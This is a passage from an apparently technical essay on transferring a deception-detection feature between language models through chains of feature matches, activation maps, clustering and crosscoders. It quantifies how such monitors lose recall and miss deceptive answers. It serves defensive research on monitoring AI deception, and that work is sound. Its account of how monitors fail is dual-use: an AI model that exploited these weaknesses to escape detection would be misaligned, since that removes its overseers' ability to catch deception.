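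If each of the five links in a chain is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability that all five are right is 77 per cent when errors are independent, and between 75 and 95 per cent whatever the dependence. Shared flaws can raise the figure above 77 per cent, because errors that tend to occur together leave more chains with no error at all. But the 95 per cent is an average over features, and the team cares about one feature. Suppose that links are right 99 per cent of the time for 90 per cent of features, and only 59 per cent of the time for the other 10 per cent. The average link is still right 95 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of all chains are right, but for the difficult features only 7 per cent are. Rare features match less reliably, so a deception feature could well be one of the difficult ones.

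A wrong match does more damage when several models depend on it. If ten later models all get their deception feature through B, and the match from A to B has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten monitors are wrong together. With ten independent matches, each with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least half are wrong is less than 1 in 10,000. The team also can't check a route to D by comparing it with another route that starts with the same match from A to B, because both would carry the same wrong feature and agree. A wrong match can also merge whole groups of features once the team starts clustering them.

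The same problem arises when linking records about people. Sadinle and Fienberg (2012), in *A Generalized Fellegi–Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage*, sought to combine three lists of homicides in Colombia, kept by the census bureau, the police and the forensics institute. If record a links to b and b links to c, a direct comparison of a and c may still reject the match. All three records could refer to the same person, with an error in one of them, or only two could, or each could refer to a different person. Separate pairwise comparisons can't settle which, so Sadinle and Fienberg compare all three records at once and estimate a probability for each of the five possible patterns. With features, the team should likewise suspect the chain when a direct comparison fails, but the failure doesn't show which link is wrong.

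All these figures assume that if every match in a chain is correct, the first and last items also match. This is true when matching people, but it may not be true for features, because someone could reasonably match a narrow feature to a broad one, and then match that broad feature to a different narrow one.

### Composing maps

The team can also carry a detector with maps between whole activation spaces, and their errors combine differently. Let M₁ turn A's activations into estimates of B's, and let M₂ turn B's into estimates of C's. Write h for each model's activation on the same input and e for each map's error, and leave out constant offsets:

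h_B = M₁h_A + e₁

h_C = M₂h_B + e₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives the error of the composed map:

h_C − M₂M₁h_A = e₂ + M₂e₁

The second map passes on the first map's error and may enlarge it. If s is the largest factor by which M₂ stretches any vector, the total error is at most |e₂| + s|e₁|. A rotation has s = 1, so it adds its own error without enlarging the first. For a general linear map, s can be any size. If two later maps each stretch an error by a factor of 3, an error of 5 per cent at the first link becomes 45 per cent at the end. This can happen even if M₂ fits well, because researchers fit M₂ to real activations from B. The data barely constrain the map in directions where those activations hardly vary, and M₁'s errors can lie in those directions. Penalising large weights when fitting M₂ reduces the risk.

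To use A's probe on a later model, the maps have to run from the later model back to A. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) do this with one link in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They turn the larger model's activations into estimates of the smaller model's, then apply the smaller model's probe. If the probe's weights are w and the total error in the estimate of A's activations is e, the score is off by w·e. Only the error along the probe's direction affects the score, so the deception score can be badly wrong even when the chain of maps has an excellent overall fit, or accurate when the fit is mediocre.

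Information can also be lost permanently, because a linear map into a narrower space sends some directions to zero and no later map can recover them. Mapping from Gemma-2-9B into the narrower Gemma-2-2B and back loses at least 1,280 directions. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such round trips by mapping a model's activations into another model and back, then letting the first model continue from the result. Going from 9B through 2B and back raised the error in predicting the next token by 13 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for going from 2B through 9B and back. In their two pairs of smaller models, the round trip through the narrower model raised the error by 4.7 and 1.4 per cent.

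These figures are probably close to the best case, because the researchers trained each pair of maps together and penalised them for failing to undo each other. Maps that different groups fit separately would lack this advantage. However, a single map from 2B to 9B lost 39 per cent, three times as much as the round trip from 9B. The narrow space was therefore a smaller obstacle than the difference in what the two models represent.

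Kim, Mun and Han (2026) give another example of a bottleneck in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They connected five language models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Mapping activations into this space and back kept about 99 per cent of their variance for four models, but only 77 per cent for OLMo-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They think the narrower space is the likely reason, which fits the figures, because the measure gives all directions roughly equal weight and 3,072 is 75 per cent of 4,096. Yet when they used OLMo's activations in the shared space to find the matching text in another model, the first result was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time. A test of whether the right text is retrieved can therefore miss a large loss, and that loss might include the direction a detector needs.

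A good fit at one link doesn't ensure that the next model can use the translated activations. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and an explained variance of 0.88. ("Multi-hop" refers to questions that take several steps of reasoning, not to a chain of models.) When they replaced the larger model's own activations at one layer with the translated ones, the share of answers containing the right phrase fell from 8.8 to 0.3 per cent. The translated vectors were far too short, but rescaling them only raised the share to 0.8 per cent. Putting the model's own activations through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the drop. This matters most for a team that wants to suppress deception by changing activations.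 With a monitor, which only reads a score, the model never has to compute with the translated vector.

### Direct measurements of chains

No published study appears to have matched features across three separate language models and compared the indirect match, made through one of the other models, with the direct one. The closest test is within a single model. Balagansky and colleagues matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 to those of later layers, both directly and by combining the matches between neighbouring layers. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of the matched features were. The combined matches did adequately over short distances, especially in the later layers, but diverged from the direct ones over longer distances.

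A chain across models would probably diverge sooner than one across layers of a single model, because the layers write to the same residual stream and these dictionaries also started from the same random seed. But the comparison is only between descriptions, so it doesn't measure how quickly agreement in activity would fall.

Studies of image networks measured the disagreement more exactly, using single neurons. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) matched the neurons of small image classifiers one-to-one, both directly and through a third network. On average, between 50 and 80 per cent of the neurons got a different partner through the third network. This figure includes neurons with no good partner, whose forced matches are bound to be unstable. A feature with a strong partner at each link might be matched much more consistently.

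The disagreement also shows up in loops of models. If A's neurons are matched to B's, B's to C's, and C's back to A's, following the three matches should return each neuron to itself. *C^2M^3* (2024) found that matchings fitted separately generally don't do this. *Model Merging* (2026) adds that the problem can appear with only two models, because the best matching from A to B need not be the reverse of the best matching from B to A.

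For maps between whole spaces, the results depend on the kind of model. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* that chaining separately fitted maps often fails to reproduce the direct map, even when each map works well on its own pair. In *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, Sarkar (2026) compared a direct map from an image model to a text model with a route through another text model. The direct map found the right caption 1.3 per cent of the time, and the indirect route 0.3 per cent. Both figures are very low and come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about chains of good maps.

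In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for CLIP and similar models, which learn to place images near their captions. The spaces of separately trained models differed by little more than a rotation and a shift. Combined rotations stayed consistent with direct ones and sometimes worked better. We would expect this from the error formula, since rotations don't enlarge earlier errors. But the study compared the final outputs of models with very similar training objectives, and the middle layers of chat models may not line up as closely.

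A team with no direct route could check its maps for consistency by following them round a loop, but wrong matches can pass this test. If the map from A to B swaps deception with role-play, and the map back to A swaps them again, every activation returns to where it started, but the match in B is still wrong. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that maps with a common set of coordinates must pass loop tests, but passing doesn't show that the coordinates mean anything. A simple chain has no loops, so this test can't find errors in it. In experiments with image models, Dhimoila and colleagues trained for round-trip consistency instead of matching concepts directly, and the models failed to line up the concepts.

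### From a weaker match to missed deception

The team needs a measure of detector quality to see how a loss of correlation affects a monitor. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC), called AUROC in the studies of feature stability. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

A monitor also needs a threshold. If the monitor can raise a false alarm on at most 1 per cent of honest answers, its usefulness depends on its recall, the share of deceptive answers that score above the threshold.

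A simple model connects these to the quality of the match. Let A's scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 for both kinds of answer, with a mean of 0 for honest answers and d for deceptive ones. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

An AUC of 0.98 corresponds to d = 2.90. Now let the carried detector's score be ρ times A's score plus unrelated noise, scaled so that the variance within each class is again 1. Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores within each class. The gap between the means shrinks to ρd, so the carried detector has

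AUC = Φ(ρd/√2)

recall at 1% false alarms = Φ(ρd − 2.33)

where 2.33 is the threshold that 1 per cent of honest answers exceed. The table applies these formulas to chains under the product rule and under the bound. All the figures are illustrative.

| Links | ρ by the product rule | AUC | Recall | Lowest possible ρ | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A itself) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 72% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 72% |
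| One of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 61% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 61% |
| Two of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Three of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 42% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 4% |
| One of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 38% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Two of 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 18% | −0.02 | 0.48 | 1% |

The AUC makes the losses look small. A single link of 0.7 lowers it from 0.98 to 0.92, which many people would still consider good, but recall falls by almost half. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, A's detector catches 72 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. After two links of 0.7, the team would have to go through the same number of false alarms to find only 18 deceptive answers.

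The model makes several assumptions that could fail. It treats the noise as unrelated to deception. A carried detector would do better than the table suggests if it picked up signs of deception that A's detector missed, and worse if its noise tended to be low on deceptive answers. The model also assumes that scores are normally distributed. Dictionary features are zero on most inputs, so their scores are far from normal, and recall at 1 per cent depends heavily on the highest scores among honest answers. Finally, the formula uses the correlation within honest answers and within deceptive ones, but the team usually has a correlation over ordinary text. A value of 0.9 over ordinary text doesn't imply 0.9 within either group. How well detectors work when researchers actually carry them between models is a separate, empirical question.

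### How the meaning drifts

Errors of this kind need not come from a bad match anywhere. In the following invented example, each model's feature is active on four kinds of text, all equally common and all rare compared with the rest of the data:

| Kind of text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | yes | no | no | no |
| News reports of fraud | yes | yes | no | no |
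| Stories about liars | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The model plays a liar | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other stories | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The model plays other characters | no | no | yes | yes |
| Film scripts | no | no | no | yes |

Neighbouring features share three of their four kinds of text, so each link has a correlation of about 0.75 and passes a cut-off of 0.7. A reviewer would probably describe A's feature as deception, B's as lies and stories, C's as fiction and D's as role-play, and could accept each step as a small difference in wording. Yet A's feature and D's have a correlation of only 0.25, compared with the 0.42 given by the product rule.

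The first link lost the part of the feature that the team needed. B's feature is never active when the model deceives the user, and the team can't detect this loss from the later links, because they only compare B's feature with its successors. The remaining overlap comes from cases where the model plays a liar, so D's feature would also look convincing in a test that asks D to act out a deception.

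Reviewing descriptions is unlikely to stop the drift, because judgements of similarity tend to be generous. The instructions that Balagansky and colleagues gave their language model include an example of a clear match between a feature for words about data labelling and classification and one for labels or identifiers in a structured format. These features are related, but a few matches this loose could lead to a feature very different from the first.

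The team can limit the drift by comparing every new candidate with A's feature as well as with the previous one in the chain. This doesn't require access to A if the team saved A's feature values on a fixed body of text while A was available. It can run the same text through D and compute r(A,D) directly, using the chain only to suggest candidates. The saved text should include the labelled deception, with honest role-play and ordinary fiction for contrast. In the example, the comparison would then show that D's feature is inactive on most of the deceptive answers and active on the honest role-play. A feature in D that passes this test might still respond only to deception in text that A wrote, and not when D itself deceives someone.

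## Grouping matches from many models into clusters

If the team still has access to all four models, it can compare every pair directly. This produces six sets of matches, which can contradict each other. A may match B and B match C while A doesn't match C, as with the homicide lists that Sadinle and Fienberg studied. To resolve these conflicts, the team must sort the features into clusters and treat each cluster as one feature. The choice of clustering method can change the result as much as the match scores do.

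### Estimating whole groupings at once

Sadinle and Fienberg's remedy is to estimate a probability for each of the five possible patterns of matches among three records. Their model gives each pattern p a share s_p of all triples. It also gives each pattern a probability of producing the observed comparison γ, which describes which of the three records agree on each field. The probability of a pattern is then

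P(p | γ) = s_p P(γ | p) / (the sum of s_q P(γ | q) over all patterns q)

Expectation-maximisation estimates the unknown quantities, as it does for two files. The method then assigns each triple to its most probable pattern, or leaves it undecided if the evidence is too weak to meet a chosen error rate. Every pattern is a valid grouping, so no single triple can end up with A = B and B = C but not A = C.

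Sadinle and Fienberg tested this on three lists of homicides from one province over three months. The lists held 67, 62 and 33 homicides, and analysts had already matched them by hand. Linking the files pair by pair left 43 triples with no usable decision, and the joint model agreed with the hand matching on 32 of them. On the triples that pairwise linkage could decide, its average error across the five patterns was 3.1 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for the joint model on all triples. So most of the joint model's benefit came from resolving triples where the pairwise links conflicted. The choice of fields mattered far more. When the joint model checked ages and dates only for exact equality, its average error was 34 per cent.

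The computation required grows very quickly with the number of files. There are 5 patterns for three files, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. With B patterns and F fields, the model has B(BF + 1) parameters. For three fields, that is 80 parameters with three files, 690 with four and about 40 billion with ten. The number of combinations to classify also grows very quickly. Three dictionaries of 32,768 features have 35 trillion triples, and four have about 10¹⁸ quadruples. Binette and Steorts consider the method impractical for more than three databases.

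It also works less well for matching features than for matching people. If two records give the same town and the second agrees with a third, all three agree, so agreement on a field always forms one of the five patterns. Features are compared by whether their correlation is above a cut-off, and two of the three pairs can pass while the third fails. The team would have to add those patterns to the model.

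Binette and Steorts describe a different family of models, which link each record to an unknown person instead of to other records. One version handles hundreds of thousands of records, about the number of features in four large dictionaries. These models give a probability for each grouping, which most clustering rules don't. To use one, the team would need to model how each dictionary distorts a shared concept, much as existing models describe how a clerk misspells a name. The more common approach is to score pairs and then apply a clustering rule.

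### Five rules on one table

Here are invented correlations for five features. A, C and D have one candidate each, and B has two that overlap:

| | B1 | B2 | C1 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| B1 | | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| B2 | | | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| C1 | | | | 0.50 |

Suppose that a score of at least 0.7 counts as a link.

**Connected components** puts two features in the same cluster if any path of links joins them. A1 links to every other feature, so all five are in one cluster.

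**Complete linkage** starts with each feature in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. It measures the closeness of two clusters by the lowest score between a member of one and a member of the other, and stops when no pair of clusters reaches 0.7. Here it joins A1 and B1, then adds B2, whose lower score with those two is 0.76. C1 stays out because its score with B1 and B2 is 0.66, and D1 stays out because its score with B2 is 0.50.

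**Average linkage** works the same way but uses the mean score. After A1, B1 and B2 have joined, C1's mean score with them is 0.72, so C1 joins too. D1's mean score is 0.66, so D1 stays out.

**Correlation clustering** groups features so that the grouping agrees with as many pairs as possible. A pair agrees if its features are linked and in the same cluster, or unlinked and in different clusters. The best grouping here puts A1, B1, B2 and D1 together and leaves C1 alone, which agrees with eight of the ten pairs. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so analysts use approximations for large problems.

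Any rule can be limited to **one feature per model** in each cluster. A simple version goes through the links from strongest to weakest and merges the two clusters that each link connects, unless the merged cluster would contain two features from one model. B1 joins A1 first, which excludes B2, and then C1 and D1 join the same cluster.

| Rule | Cluster containing A1 | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | A1, B1, B2, C1, D1 | none |
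| Complete linkage | A1, B1, B2 | C1, D1 |
| Average linkage | A1, B1, B2, C1 | D1 |
| Correlation clustering | A1, B1, B2, D1 | C1 |
| One feature per model | A1, B1, C1, D1 | B2 |

If A1 is the deception feature, each rule would give the team a different set of detectors. The rules disagree on C1 and D1 because of the cut-off. C1 has one strong link to the group and two scores of 0.66, just below the cut-off, while D1 has two modest links and one score well below it. Average linkage uses the scores and selects C1, whereas correlation clustering only counts links and selects D1. Without knowing how noisy the scores are, I see no general reason to trust one over the other.

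### How one false link merges two concepts

Connected components is quick to compute and needs only one link to merge two clusters, which becomes a serious weakness as the number of models grows. Suppose that ten models each have one feature for deception and one for fiction. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a deception feature with a fiction feature. Ten of these pairs lie within a single model, which leaves 90 false pairs between models. If each has probability f of passing the test, and errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

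1 − (1 − f)⁹⁰

This is 8.6 per cent at a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, and 59.5 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the true links connect each concept's ten features, so that a single false link merges all twenty.

Real dictionaries hold thousands of concepts, and each could merge with any of the others. Suppose the ten models share 10,000 concepts and the test is wrong only once in a million pairs. Each concept then averages 90 × 9,999 / 1,000,000 = 0.9 false links to other concepts, so its chance of merging with at least one is again about 59 per cent. In a random network, one giant cluster forms once the average rises above one link. With 15 models, the average would be 2.1, and about 82 per cent of the concepts would end up in a single cluster.

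Complete linkage avoids this, because it would merge the two groups of ten only if every pair passed. But it also breaks up true clusters. If true partners pass the test 80 per cent of the time, independently, all six pairs among four partners pass only 26 per cent of the time, whereas connected components would keep the four together 97 per cent of the time. With ten models, complete linkage would find the whole group about once in 23,000 tries. Average linkage is probably a better default for many models, since one false link barely changes the mean of 90 scores and a few true pairs scoring just below the threshold don't break up a group.

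False links between features are unlikely to be independent. If deception and fiction features both respond to the word "lie", the test may wrongly match them in most pairs of models. For the same overall error rate, fewer concepts would wrongly merge than if the errors were independent, but even a cautious clustering rule such as complete linkage could make those mergers. Such rules protect against scattered errors but do little about a score that is wrong in the same way across models.

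Loose merging is less of a problem when researchers want broad groups. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) linked features of one driving model whenever their correlation exceeded 0.35, then used the connected components as clusters. They got four clusters of 27 to 64 features, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead. A method with no cut-off gave 94.3 per cent of the features the same label. The four clusters help describe what the model represents, but 64 features can't reasonably be treated as copies of one feature.

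### Using loops to find bad links

Computer vision researchers have a similar problem when they match points, such as the corner of an eye, across many photographs. Their main tool is cycle consistency, which requires every loop of matches to return to the point where it started.

Let P be a table with one row and one column for every feature in every model, with a 1 where two features match and a 0 elsewhere. Each feature matches itself. Now imagine a common list of distinct items, which vision researchers call the universe, and let X be a table that records which item each feature belongs to. Two features match if they belong to the same item, so

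P = XXᵀ

*Multi-Image Semantic Matching by Mining Consistent Features* (Wang, Zhou and Daniilidis, 2017) uses the fact that a set of matches is cycle-consistent exactly when P can be written this way. Consistent matches therefore form a clustering, with each column of X representing one cluster.

The conflict between A, B and C shows why. If A1 matches B1 and B1 matches C1, but A1 doesn't match C1, the rows of P are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For v = (1, −1, 1), vᵀPv = 3 − 4 = −1. If P were XXᵀ, vᵀPv would be the squared length of Xᵀv, which can't be negative, so no common list can produce these matches. Adding the missing match between A1 and C1 raises vᵀPv to 1, and a common list with a single item then produces all three matches.

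When every pair of models has been compared, the team only has to check loops of three. Tourani, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Cycle-Consistency Based Unsupervised Deep Graph Matching*, give a formula for counting the bad ones. For three features from different models, let x, y and z be 1 if the corresponding link is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

xy + yz + xz − 3xyz

is 1 if exactly two of the links are present, and 0 otherwise. They use the total to train a matching network without labelled matches, but the same count can help to locate a false link.

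In the example with ten models, suppose all the true links are present and one false link joins A's deception feature to B's fiction feature. For each of the other eight models, the false link forms a broken triangle with that model's deception feature and another with its fiction feature, so it lies in 16 broken triangles. No true link lies in more than one. Removing the false link repairs all 16. With only four models, the false link would lie in four broken triangles.

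This works much less well when many true links are missing. If each true link is present 80 per cent of the time, three true partners form a complete triangle 51 per cent of the time and a broken one 38 per cent of the time, even with no false matches. *Multi-Image Matching via Fast Alternating Minimization* (Zhou, Zhu and Daniilidis, 2015) points out that methods which search for bad loops need most of the original matches to be correct. A triangle can also be broken because one link scores slightly too low to count. In the table of five features, the link from A1 to C1 lies in three broken triangles if we count both of B's features, but two of them depend on scores of 0.66. The team should check the score of the missing link before removing a present one.

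Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the cut-off last. They search for a table P that agrees with the original scores and has low rank, which keeps the common list short. A weak score can then survive if scores from the other models support it. The method also allows a feature to have no partner. Each step took about 10 seconds for 20 images with 500 points each, and the time grows in proportion to the length of the list and the square of the total number of points. Four full dictionaries would probably need more than a day per step, so the team would have to shorten its list of candidates first.

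Wang and colleagues instead keep only the points that they can match consistently across all the images. On seven sets of images with hand-marked points, ordinary pairwise matching found between 30 and 86 per cent of the true matches. Enforcing consistency raised this share on every set, to between 40 and 95 per cent. But on the hardest set, three earlier joint methods, including that of Zhou and colleagues, found only 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pairwise matching. Joint matching seems to help most when the original matches are already fairly good.

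Wang and colleagues' method also assumes that each selected item appears in every image. If model C has no deception feature, this assumption would force one of its other features into the deception cluster. It is safer to allow clusters that don't include every model.

### Consistent matches can all be wrong

Suppose the team matches features by number, so that feature 1 in A is matched to feature 1 in B, C and D, and so on. Nearly all these matches are wrong, because the numbering of a dictionary is arbitrary. Yet following the matches around any loop of models still leads back to the starting feature, and P = XXᵀ holds exactly.

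The same applies to any method that builds consistency in. *C^2M^3* matches the neurons of each network to a common list, so its loops close by design. When the researchers sent a network's weights round a loop of three networks, the weights ended up a distance of about 41 from where they began with separate pairwise matchings, and 0 with the common list. This distance doesn't measure whether the matches are accurate. Better evidence comes from averaging the matched weights of five image classifiers into one network. In one test, the merged network classified 69 per cent of images correctly, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier method.

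The team could plausibly name a cluster "deception" when its features actually respond to stories about liars. The features really would be the same across models, so every pair would score well, and following the matches around any loop of models would lead back to the starting feature. Only labelled examples of deception could reveal that the name was wrong.

### How studies of neural networks grouped features

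Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, grouped features from 20 image classifiers that differed in their random seeds and training samples. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last layer as its features, which gave 1,000 features. Finding the best matching across more than two networks is computationally hard (NP-complete), so they used a greedy method. It takes each unassigned feature in turn, starts a new cluster with it, and adds features from other networks whose correlation with that starting feature is above a cut-off. A feature moves to a later cluster if it correlates more strongly with that cluster's starting feature. This produced 680 clusters.

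The method doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, so a feature with no good partner can stay alone. But members only have to resemble the feature that started the cluster, and the result can depend on the order in which the method visits features. The cut-off was also loose. It was the 90th percentile of all the correlations, so a typical feature had correlations above it with about 95 features from the other 19 networks, or five per network. Connected components would probably have merged almost everything at that cut-off. Jiang and colleagues found similar overall patterns with cut-offs from 0.75 to 0.95, which supports their conclusions about how common features are but doesn't validate any one cluster.

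In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) kept the same kind of features and the same percentile but switched to complete linkage, so that the order of the features would not matter. They tested whether a network that had "unlearned" some training data had the same features as networks retrained without it. They clustered the features of the retrained networks, averaged each cluster into a centroid, and looked for each centroid's best match in the unlearned networks.

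For this second step they doubled the cut-off, up to a maximum of 1. Features within a cluster only had to pass a loose test with each other, so passing the same test with the centroid would not show close agreement. Another reason for a stricter rule is that averaging cancels the members' individual noise, which raises correlations with the centroid. Suppose four members correlate at 0.7 with each other, and a new feature from model E correlates at 0.62 with each of them. Its correlation with their average is about 0.70. With a cut-off between 0.62 and 0.70, a team that compared the new feature only with the centroid would accept it, even though it fails against every member.

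Dolgova and colleagues also tested whether their clusters affected behaviour. Putting the missing features back into an unlearned network closed most of its performance gap with the retrained networks on new tasks, but adding random features did not. This is stronger evidence than any similarity score, though the test covered only image classifiers and large directions of variation. A rare deception feature would be much harder to test this way.

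Peng and colleagues use an exclusive rule, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the cut-off. In the table of five features, A1 has no exclusive partner at 0.7 or 0.85. At 0.88, B1 is its only remaining partner, so the pair counts. Lowering the cut-off can therefore reduce the number of matches, whereas under most rules it can only add matches. The exclusive rule suits a team that wants a few trustworthy matches to start from, but it tends to reject features that one of the dictionaries has split.

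### Features that split or merge

Limiting each cluster to one feature per model has the same weakness as one-to-one matching when dictionaries divide concepts differently. Suppose model B has one feature for deception, model A has two, for lies about facts and lies about intentions, and model C has two, for false statements and misleading omissions. If each pair splits deception equally and the two splits are unrelated, each feature in A and C correlates at about 0.71 with B's feature, and each feature in A correlates at 0.5 with each feature in C.

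At a cut-off of 0.7, B's feature links to all four halves, but the halves do not link to each other. A limit of one feature per model would keep one half from A and one from C, so a monitor on A would miss half the deception. Complete linkage would keep only B's feature and one of the halves. Connected components would group all five features, which is the right set for a monitor, although this rule is the most dangerous when links are false.

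The pattern of links doesn't show which situation the team is in, because a broad feature that covers both deception and fiction would produce the same pattern. The team needs to look at the parts themselves. Peng and colleagues describe a feature in a dictionary of width 4,096 that mixes the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. Their dictionary of width 131,072 has separate features for these. Grouping them all would accurately reflect the small dictionary, but the group would be useless for finding texts about electrical equipment.

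One way to handle splitting is to use a pairing rule that lets features share a partner. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares features between pairs of language models, uses both a one-to-one rule and a many-to-one rule. It uses the many-to-one rule to check whether all of a smaller dictionary fits inside a larger one. The choice of rule may hardly matter for dictionaries of the same size trained on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. The choice should matter more when dictionaries differ in size or come from different models.

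The team can also record that one feature is part of another, measured simply by the share of tokens activating feature x that also activate feature y. All the tokens that activate A's feature for lies about facts also activate B's deception feature, but only 50 per cent of the tokens that activate B's feature activate A's. If x is entirely part of y and y is entirely part of z, then x is part of z. Two features that are both part of a third may not be related to each other, and this is the case where ordinary matching makes mistakes. Chaining is less reliable when containment is approximate, because a small x can lie entirely in the few per cent of y that z doesn't cover.

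Whether one feature contains another may also depend on whether we compare their activity or their directions. In Peng and colleagues' example, the direction of the mixed feature includes the direction for "change", yet many texts that activate the "change" feature in the large dictionary don't activate the mixed feature. Activity is the measure to use for a monitor, because a monitor depends on it.

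For each cluster, the team would then keep a set of features per model, with some marked as parts. It could use the highest value in the set as the deception score. But every extra feature adds its own false alarms, so the team shouldn't add one just because it passes the cut-off.

### Measuring the quality of clusters

The usual measures, pairwise precision and pairwise recall, count pairs of features. Precision is the share of pairs placed in the same cluster that truly belong together. Recall is the share of pairs truly belonging together that the method placed in the same cluster. The table of five features shows how much these scores depend on which features truly belong together. In the first case below, the true deception group is A1, B1, B2 and C1. In the second, it is A1, B1, B2 and D1.

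| Rule | Precision and recall if C1 belongs | Precision and recall if D1 belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 60%, 100% | 60%, 100% |
| Complete linkage | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| Average linkage | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% |
| Correlation clustering | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| One feature per model | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

The team can't tell from the scores which column applies, so it needs some pairs whose status it knows. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of pairs inside clusters. Recall is harder to estimate because the true pairs that the method separated are scattered among billions of others.

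Large clusters also dominate pairwise measures. Suppose that ten models share 1,000 concepts, and a method gets 900 of them exactly right but merges the other 100 into one cluster. Counting only pairs between models, the 900 good clusters contain 40,500 pairs and the bad one contains 450,000. Pairwise precision is therefore 9 per cent, although nine features in ten are in a perfect cluster. Calculating the share of each feature's partners in other models that are correct, then averaging over features, gives 90 per cent. Pairwise precision is useful for detecting a giant cluster, while the per-feature average is closer to what a user of a random feature would experience.

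Neither describes the deception cluster. Sadinle and Fienberg had a similar problem. Nearly all their triples consisted of three different people, so a method could score well overall while missing most of the real matches. They calculated the error separately for each of the five patterns and averaged the results. The team should likewise report errors separately for rare features and, if it has enough labelled pairs, for deception-related features.

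To test their method against known answers, Sadinle and Fienberg made three copies of one list of homicides, each with random errors, and checked how well the method matched the records across copies. Larger errors caused it to miss true triples and create false ones. Adding an unreliable field made the results worse. Blocking, which here meant comparing only records with the same town and sex, improved the results greatly, so it can be worth using even when computing time is not a concern.

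The team could do the same with A's dictionary by making several copies, adding noise to the feature values, shuffling the order and running the full clustering procedure on them. If the procedure can't recover A's deception feature from these copies, it is unlikely to find it in B. Success would be weaker evidence, because the copies contain no split features or orphans, and real dictionaries have many of both.

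## Using one shared feature space instead of pairwise matches

A shared feature space prevents the conflicts that clustering has to resolve after the team has compared every pair of models. The team connects each model once to a common space, so N models take N connections instead of N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4 instead of 6 for the team's four models, and 50 instead of 1,225 for fifty models. Each feature has the same number in every model, so matches can't contradict each other, and a match between models A and D doesn't have to go through B and C. However, training can make models appear to share features that they don't.

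### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads the activations of all the models at one token and turns them into a single code. If hₘ is the activation of model m, and dᵢ(m) is the direction of feature i in that model, then

f = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W_N h_N + c)

hₘ ≈ bₘ + f₁d₁(m) + f₂d₂(m) + …

Each feature has one strength fᵢ for all the models and a separate direction in each. In the original version by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises the sum of the models' rebuilding errors plus a sparsity penalty. Feature i adds to the penalty its strength times the total length of its directions, so a feature that only helps to rebuild A ends up with a direction close to zero in B. Researchers compare the lengths for two models with

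R = ‖dᵢ(A)‖ / (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)

which is near 1 for a feature of A alone, near 0 for a feature of B alone, and near 0.5 for a shared one. In the crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, between four and five thousand of the million features belonged to each model alone. Most of these had no obvious meaning.

A crosscoder could indicate to the team whether B has a deception feature at all. It is awkward as a monitor because the strength fᵢ depends on every model, so the team would have to run A, C and D on the same text just to monitor B. The strength also doesn't show which model the signal came from. It could come entirely from A's activations, and feature i would still get a sizeable direction in B if something in B tends to vary with it. A shared crosscoder feature therefore helps to reconstruct both models' activations, but it isn't necessarily something both models compute.

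### Why joint training favours shared features

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains why crosscoders tend to find shared features. Suppose a feature reduces reconstruction error by g and adds a sparsity penalty of p for each model it appears in. Its net benefit is g − p if it is exclusive to one model and 2(g − p) if two models share it. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training therefore favors the shared ones. By the same reasoning, a feature common to four models has four times the net benefit of an exclusive one.

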